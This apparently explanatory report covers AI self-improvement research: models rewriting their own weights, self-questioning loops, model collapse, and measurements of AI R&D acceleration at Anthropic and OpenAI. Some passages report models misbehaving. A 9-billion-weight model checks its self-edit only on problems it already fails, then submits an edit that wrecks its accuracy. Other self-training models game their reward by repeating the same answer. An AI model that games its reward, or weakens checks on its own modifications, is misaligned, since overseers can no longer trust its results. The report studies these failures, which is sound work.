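The model also learns to write better self-edits, which makes the process partly recursive. It writes several candidates, the system applies them and tests the results, and reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that helped.

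However, the updates from self-edits don't accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode. The model may get better at writing self-edits, but it doesn't keep what it learned from the previous one.

### Editing the weights directly

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training program altogether. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through Python and blocked every tool that could train it. They call the method self-rewriting. In its later version, a session runs as follows:

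1. The model answers 256 practice mathematics problems and receives its graded answers.
2. It looks for the cause of its failures. It can inspect its weights and its hidden states, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next.
3. It writes code that changes some of the weights.
4. It compares the edited version with the original on the same practice problems, and revises or drops the edit. It may run the network 20 times in all.
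5. A program tests the final edit on practice problems that the model could not use, and the model decides whether to submit it.

The model that does the editing keeps its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't impair its judgement. A session takes a few hours on a single chip.

In one early session, the model noticed that 96 percent of its finished answers were correct but that most answers ran out of tokens before they were finished. It compared the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers in layer 8 and calculated the direction *u* in which they differed. Then it replaced each of the layer's two output matrices *W* with

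*W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

The term *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the matrix's output that points along *u*. The edit weakens this part by 5 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent on 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each.

The largest gain came from a simpler edit. The model added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which carry a running summary of the earlier text. According to the model, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy on the 490 problems rose 6.6 points to 63.8 percent.

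Most of this gain probably comes from the model finishing more answers rather than getting better at mathematics. The share of answers that hit the limit of 16,384 tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, slightly more than accuracy rose. A higher limit might also have rescued some of the unfinished answers, since only about a sixth of them had ended in a repeating loop. But a higher limit takes more compute for every long answer, while the edit adds none once the model has made it. If older text does fade faster after the edit, tasks that depend on details from much earlier could suffer. Mathematics problems are mostly short, so tests on them would not reveal this.

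### Eight sessions, but not eight steps

Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions of this kind and report that the accuracy of the model in use never fell. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The three edits brought accuracy to 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent.

Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the improvement did not compound. The eight sessions were separate attempts at the same task, differing only in their random seeds. Three different results in random order have a one-in-six chance of ascending.

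Zhang and Li built SelfWrite, a loop whose improvements do compound. In each generation, a newer 27-billion-weight Qwen model answers 500 new problems and then writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A program scores every candidate on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the weights if it beats the current model. The edited model then writes the next round of edits.

Over five generations, the score on the hidden problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. On a separate test set not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent. As with AIDE², the score used for selection is probably a little too high. The 1.45-point gain on the test set may also be partly luck, because the margin of error was about 1.5 points in Fan and colleagues' tests, which used about as many problems and twice as many answers to each.

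Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves together with the model it edits. Their results don't establish this because they lack a control run in which the original model writes all the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments included such a run.

### The damaged copy and the smaller models

An edit to an undamaged model can fail because the model is bad at editing or because no simple edit would help. To tell these causes apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with strong random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, told only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

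The model first tried editing the early layers, which didn't work. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found a matrix in layer 30 where the largest was 1,397 times the median. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the damaged copy's accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. The model had correctly identified the damaged matrix, but capping values only there would have raised accuracy to 55 percent.

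The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Over six image benchmarks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the undamaged model. The model had evidently removed a general fault, not just found a trick for mathematics problems. But to create the fault, the researchers had to use noise strong enough to stand out, because weaker noise in the same rows had hardly affected accuracy.

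Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The model with 2 billion weights wrote code that nearly always crashed, and it once described itself as a text model without weights it could edit. The 4-billion model tested its edited version against the original 17 times, and the edited version solved no problems in any of these tests. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already failed, so the test could not reveal any harm. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

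Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible because the larger model reasoned about its test results, while the smaller ones mostly guessed. But Fan and colleagues analysed only one session of each smaller model working on its own weights, and even the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits in most of its sessions.

### Why closed loops decay

Schaul's conditions help to explain why some of these loops improve a model and others ruin it. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers an agent that learns in a closed system, with no new information from outside. It can master any ability, Schaul argues, if three conditions hold:

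- **Feedback.** The signal it learns from must be informative and must stay in line with what an outside observer would count as success.
- **Coverage.** The data it produces must remain broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity.** It must have enough memory and computing power to learn from the data.

Even a critic that ranks every answer correctly is no help if the agent never produces the best one. The agent also can't repair bad feedback by learning more, because it uses that feedback to tell better answers from worse ones.

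R-Zero's feedback got worse as training went on. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent. The invalid questions had faults such as a missing condition or a contradiction. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, and only 27.6 percent of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. A question without a right answer tends to produce disagreement, so it can easily pass the filter as a usefully hard one.

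To measure how much harm this did, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by Sol in the other. The model scored 46.2 percent before training, 49.9 percent after training on the repaired set, and 46.5 percent after training on the unrepaired one, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of training.

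Even valid questions can get wrong labels when the Solver votes on the answer. *Co-rewarding* describes how such methods often collapse because the model exploits the reward by repeating the same answer, even when it is wrong. As remedies, the paper proposes comparing answers to differently worded versions of a question or taking the labels from a reference model that changes more slowly.

Loss of variety breaks the coverage condition. In a sample of 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round, three types made up 59.5 percent. The penalty for repetition didn't prevent this because it grouped questions by wording. It split the most common type into 22 clusters and penalised each question in proportion to the size of its cluster. If the clusters were equally large, each question received only 1/22 of the penalty it would have received if the whole type had been one cluster. *RISE* (2026), a similar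 system for questions about images, balances its training data across skills.

Forgetting also breaks the coverage condition. Many abilities share the same weights, so training on new material can damage an old skill unless the training also includes that skill. Liu and colleagues note that later changes to a system can degrade what it could do before. The usual precaution is to mix old examples with the new ones.

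| Failure | Example | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers become labels | The Solver votes on a question that has no right answer | Feedback |
| Variety shrinks | Three types make up most of R-Zero's questions | Coverage |
| Old skills fade | New training data no longer exercises them | Coverage |
| The model can't use what it is told | The 4-billion model keeps adding edits after failed tests | Capacity |

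Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, addresses the first three. Before the loop starts, the Solver learns to reject invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. It practises on some of these examples in every round to retain the skill. To keep the questions varied, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any has the same mathematical structure. A question whose type makes up 10 percent of the batch passes about 43 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for one whose type makes up 30 percent.

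After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points higher than the original model. The repairs prevented the collapse but didn't make the gains accelerate. R-Quest's best score in the first five rounds was 51.64 percent, and its score after ten was 51.92 percent. It also began with lessons from a stronger model, so the system was not fully closed.

### Model collapse and fresh data

The best-known theory of decay in such loops is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. In a review of the limits of self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues explain it as the loss of diversity when each generation of models trains on data that earlier generations wrote, with rare content disappearing first.

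Suppose 1 percent of texts mention a rare disease, and each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. If the next model trains on 100 texts from this one, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, neither that model nor its successors will mention it. A larger sample delays such losses, but under these assumptions, chance eventually removes one topic after another.

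The example assumes that each model's output replaces the earlier data, that no information comes in from outside, and that nobody selects the output for quality. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result. If developers keep the original texts and add each model's output, the disease stays in the data. If they collect fresh texts from outside in every generation, the disease can return even after it has been lost.

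A program that removes wrong answers from model-written data adds information about which answers are right, so the next model can be better than the one that wrote the data, as in STaR. But checking for correctness doesn't restore variety, because a thousand correct solutions to the same kind of problem would all pass.

A little outside data is not always enough, either. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of model-written data could stop a larger training set from producing a better model. That result concerns unchecked data, and it describes a limit on further gains more than a steady decline.

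*RemoteZero* (2026) shows how fresh data can help a system that trains itself to answer questions about satellite images without human labels. Over six rounds, the system's accuracy on a test set rose from 63.2 to 71.3 percent, but the last round added only half a point. The researchers then doubled the number of training questions at each step and concluded that the plateau had come mainly from the fixed pool of data rather than a built-in limit of the method.

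Companies don't have to train models entirely on model-generated data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI is already helping to create better training data for later models. They add that models may get around a shortage of good text by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. These interactions provide new information because the environment determines the results.

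### Why mathematics and code came first

In code, feedback can come from running the program. According to Liu and colleagues, *Absolute Zero*, another system that sets its own tasks, runs programs to check both the tasks and the answers. Its labels therefore don't depend on a vote. In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with the known answer, and a proof checker can test a whole argument. Schaul imagines a system that proves theorems, adds the verified results to its collection and uses them in harder proofs. This avoids most of the feedback problem, although the system still has to find interesting things to prove.

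In mathematics, a model's answers can normally be checked against known ones. R-Zero loses this advantage because nobody has the answers to its mathematics questions.

There is some evidence of gains outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on general reasoning benchmarks by 7.54 points, more than in mathematics. In Li and colleagues' comparison, R-Quest raised the same model's scores on general reasoning and code by about 4 points each, although it had trained on mathematics questions. These results suggest that some of what the models learn carries over. But the benchmarks have known answers, so they don't show whether a model would also get better at work that is hard to grade.

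Other systems replace the exact check with outside evidence. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions by searching. One model writes questions that require several steps, another looks for the answers, and both depend on a search tool for information they don't already have. This works for facts someone has written down, but it's less clear that it works for judging an essay or a research plan.

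For tasks like those, a system needs a judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trains one alongside the Challenger and the Solver. But a model trained heavily on a judge's verdicts will also learn the judge's mistakes. Human judgements would be more reliable, but Schaul notes that a system that needs them is no longer closed. If developers train a model to imitate those judgements, the loop can run without people again, but the agent may find answers that score well with that model but that people would rate poorly.

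## Measured acceleration at Anthropic

A large gain on one part of AI development, such as a kernel or a small training run, may hardly change how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic has published figures on its work as a whole, and in autumn 2026 it let outside researchers examine whether its models were improving faster.

### More code per engineer

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, Anthropic had also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

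None of these figures measures research progress. The 80 percent is a share, so it would be just as high if engineers had Claude write their code and produced no more than before. The eightfold increase does measure output, but in lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may use fifty lines where an engineer would have used twenty. Research also needs more than code. Once its code is written, an experiment may still have to wait for chips, and it may have been a bad idea.

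Still, eight times as much code probably makes some difference. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. Kwa relies on standard economic assumptions and assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025.

The effect of extra code on research output depends on how much code matters to research and how much of the new code is useful. Suppose a researcher's output is *C*ᵃ*R*¹⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the amount of useful code, *R* is all other work and *a* is the weight of code in research. If *C* rises eightfold and *R* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ, so it doubles when *a* is one third. If half of the new code is useless, *C* rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

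### What people say about their own speed

The fourfold estimate addresses the question more directly, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

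In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of people's work and its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. With one wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR sees some reasons to doubt even these numbers.

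Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

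Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that with a true fourfold gain, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The staff would be four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, considers a gain of this size very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI speeds up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times.

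Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the danger from AI that automates AI research, among other risks. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

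### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

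The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the date most employees got access. This matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees it. METR worked from scores and records, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

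To compare models from different years, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

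| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It is based partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

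The second row of the table is a reason to be careful with the first. The 95 percent interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty about the scale, which has no natural unit. Nobody can directly measure whether a step from 150 to 160 points is as large as one from 140 to 150, so the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions about task difficulty. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If each of the later points represents only 60 percent as much progress as an earlier one, the pace rose by a factor of 1.14 rather than 1.9. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

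According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

A one-time jump could also explain the measured acceleration. If one unusually good model appears and progress then continues at its old pace, a measurement over the whole year will still show faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos. The recent unreleased models make this much less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from about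 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or a model can grade. How far this carries over to messier work is uncertain. The models are also getting close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute had not been growing faster than before. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

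The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But a gain of that size would not necessarily conflict with a mere doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work to double it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

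1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to do so by more than a factor of two. For example, if each source used to contribute half of the growth, algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
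3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months of it, the necessary speedup in labour may be about 10 times.

Cotra calls this very uncertain but notes that it lines up with the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is weak support, since the formula is very simple and the poll was informal. The argument is still useful because it implies that, if experiments limit research, even a very large gain in how fast people work produces a much smaller gain in how fast models improve. It also makes Redwood Research's doubts about a fourfold gain in the spring hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for October, unless the help from AI grew a great deal in between or much of the acceleration had other causes.

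Mowshowitz notes that the finding surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) names computing power and data as examples of what might have held Anthropic back. METR's finding could matter more than the doubling itself because it concerns whether the acceleration can continue, but readers cannot check it.

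Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

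Readers can therefore examine the index and its wide range of estimates, but not the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR saw internal research data that could have distinguished a benchmark effect from a real change in the research, and it may well have had good grounds for its conclusions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw the same material might have reached a different figure.

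Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

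### Human judgement as the remaining limit

Anthropic's own account from June mentions bottlenecks. Engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff had far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. This doesn't contradict METR, since a bottleneck can hold back part of the work while the whole still speeds up. Anthropic has partly addressed the review bottleneck with an automated Claude reviewer that now reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

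The second problem is harder, because someone has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Researchers often call this ability taste. If taste stays a human skill, it could limit the whole process as everything else gets faster.

Anthropic tested a small part of it on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the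 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

The improvement is probably real, since each percentage has a standard error of only about 4 points. But a score above 50 percent doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

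In real work, the model would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which. If it wins 64 percent of the time when researchers took a detour and 20 percent of the time when they didn't, it would match them overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours. In the test, a Claude model also judges proposals that nobody carried out, so a suggestion might win because it sounds sensible to a similar model.

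Anthropic's experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one tested longer stretches of research. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap and the two researchers 23 percent, but the agents worked for 800 hours, while the researchers had a week, or perhaps 80 hours between them. The costs were closer, at about $18,000 for the agents and an estimated $12,000 for the researchers at METR's rate of $150 an hour, excluding the researchers' own computing.

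This result shows that agents can design good experiments when given a well-posed problem. But people chose this problem and how to score it, and such choices are a large part of research taste. Foreseeing whether a method will be useful also takes judgement. A good score in the small setting wasn't enough to tell, since the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic thinks the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic argues that between such ideas, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is now very good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each researcher can spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude does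 the rest. Anthropic adds that models may eventually acquire this judgement, as they did other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most. Incremental research constantly involves such choices. When a large training run goes wrong, the team has to decide which of many possible causes to test first, and testing the wrong ones uses chips that other experiments need. Agents that can set up ten times as many experiments make the choice more important if there aren't enough chips to run them all.

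Anthropic's fallback argument also supports less than the "compounding acceleration" the company claims. If choosing directions takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and Claude reduces the time for everything else to zero, then by Amdahl's law the researcher can do 20 times as much work. That gain would be enormous, but it would come only once. Further acceleration would require people to choose directions faster or AI to take over some of the choosing.

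METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon might. So the acceleration METR measured comes mostly from researchers working faster with very good AI assistants.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra describes two conditions for meeting this threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

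In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was a factor just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

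In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, and extrapolates from there to very rapid progress within a year.

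Cotra's reading is reasonable, since METR estimates that the pace has about doubled and attributes most of the increase to AI. But METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that earlier pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a factor of only 1.67 by the policy's. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

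However, the policy's condition is met if Anthropic expects a doubling, even before it measures one. A company that says it may be about to reach a factor of 2 is already close to meeting that condition, even if its current pace is 1.7 times the old one.

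## The faster fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores finished models, so it can't show how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of that stage alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text and use this measure in shared safety standards. He accepts that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared standards more urgent.

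### What a scaling law predicts

Suppose a model reads the start of a line of code and gives the actual next token a probability of 40 percent. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

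A scaling law relates the loss to the computation used in training. In plots from 2020, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as

*L* = *a C*⁻ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* about 0.05. A model with a loss of 1.00 would reach 0.89 with ten times the computation, 0.79 with a hundred times and 0.71 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss slightly less than the one before, so if computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall a little more slowly each year.

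### The break in early 2026

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of 37 percent (as a geometric mean), and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. A later model had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, and OpenAI says this model started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

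Most of the fall in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came from GPT-5.3 onward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning models.

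*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), the factor is between four and ten, depending on the fit.

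The factor is large partly because the first line falls so slowly. OpenAI had improved its pretraining quickly once before. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took no more than about a year and lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the first line falls in 3.6 years.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different texts, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

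OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, that would take five or six months at the recent pace and about three years at the old one. OpenAI also says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI itself would contribute to these discoveries. OpenAI's forecast suggests that it doesn't regard the advances of 2026 as that avalanche.

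### More computation

Steady growth in computation can't explain the faster fall in loss. If OpenAI had been tripling the computation used for its models each year, then under the scaling law, computation would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year (3⁷) for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

But OpenAI may not have increased it steadily. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its supply of chips kept growing. In gw's account, OpenAI then solved the problem and could use the accumulated computing power in a few quick steps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim certainty about this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR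 for leaving it out.

The scaling law somewhat supports this account. With *b* at 0.05, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the computation. Over three and a half years, that is growth of about 2.8 times a year, which is normal for the industry. Only the timing of the fall therefore needs a special explanation, not its total size. This calculation is very rough because *b* differs between texts. With *b* at 0.1, the same fall would take 6 times the computation, and with *b* at 0.03, about 400 times.

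GPT-4.5 is another hint that size matters. It was much larger than other models released around the same time, and in early 2025 it scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. A record ordered by date mixes large models with small, cheap ones, so some of the flat stretch may only reflect a preference for cheaper models.

If the loss fell faster because of extra computation, that would not be AI-driven improvement at the model level, since the computation is an outside input. If AI-written kernels supplied some of that computation, that part would be a gain from the infrastructure level.

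### Better algorithms and better data

A better algorithm lowers the loss for the same amount of computation. Whether that improvement counts as AI-driven depends on who found the algorithm. Brockman's remark about two years of research suggests that it was mostly people, since AI systems could do much less of this work in 2024 and 2025. AI may still have helped them implement and test their ideas.

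Algorithms discovered gradually can also produce a sudden gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts network is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. If OpenAI had collected several such methods while its runs stayed about the same size, the first much larger run would have brought most of their benefit at once.

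Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. The experiment probably underestimates the gains from algorithms, because some methods help mainly at large scale and the largest runs used less than a millionth of the computation of a frontier model. Patel and Han also measured efficiency by scores on fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss.

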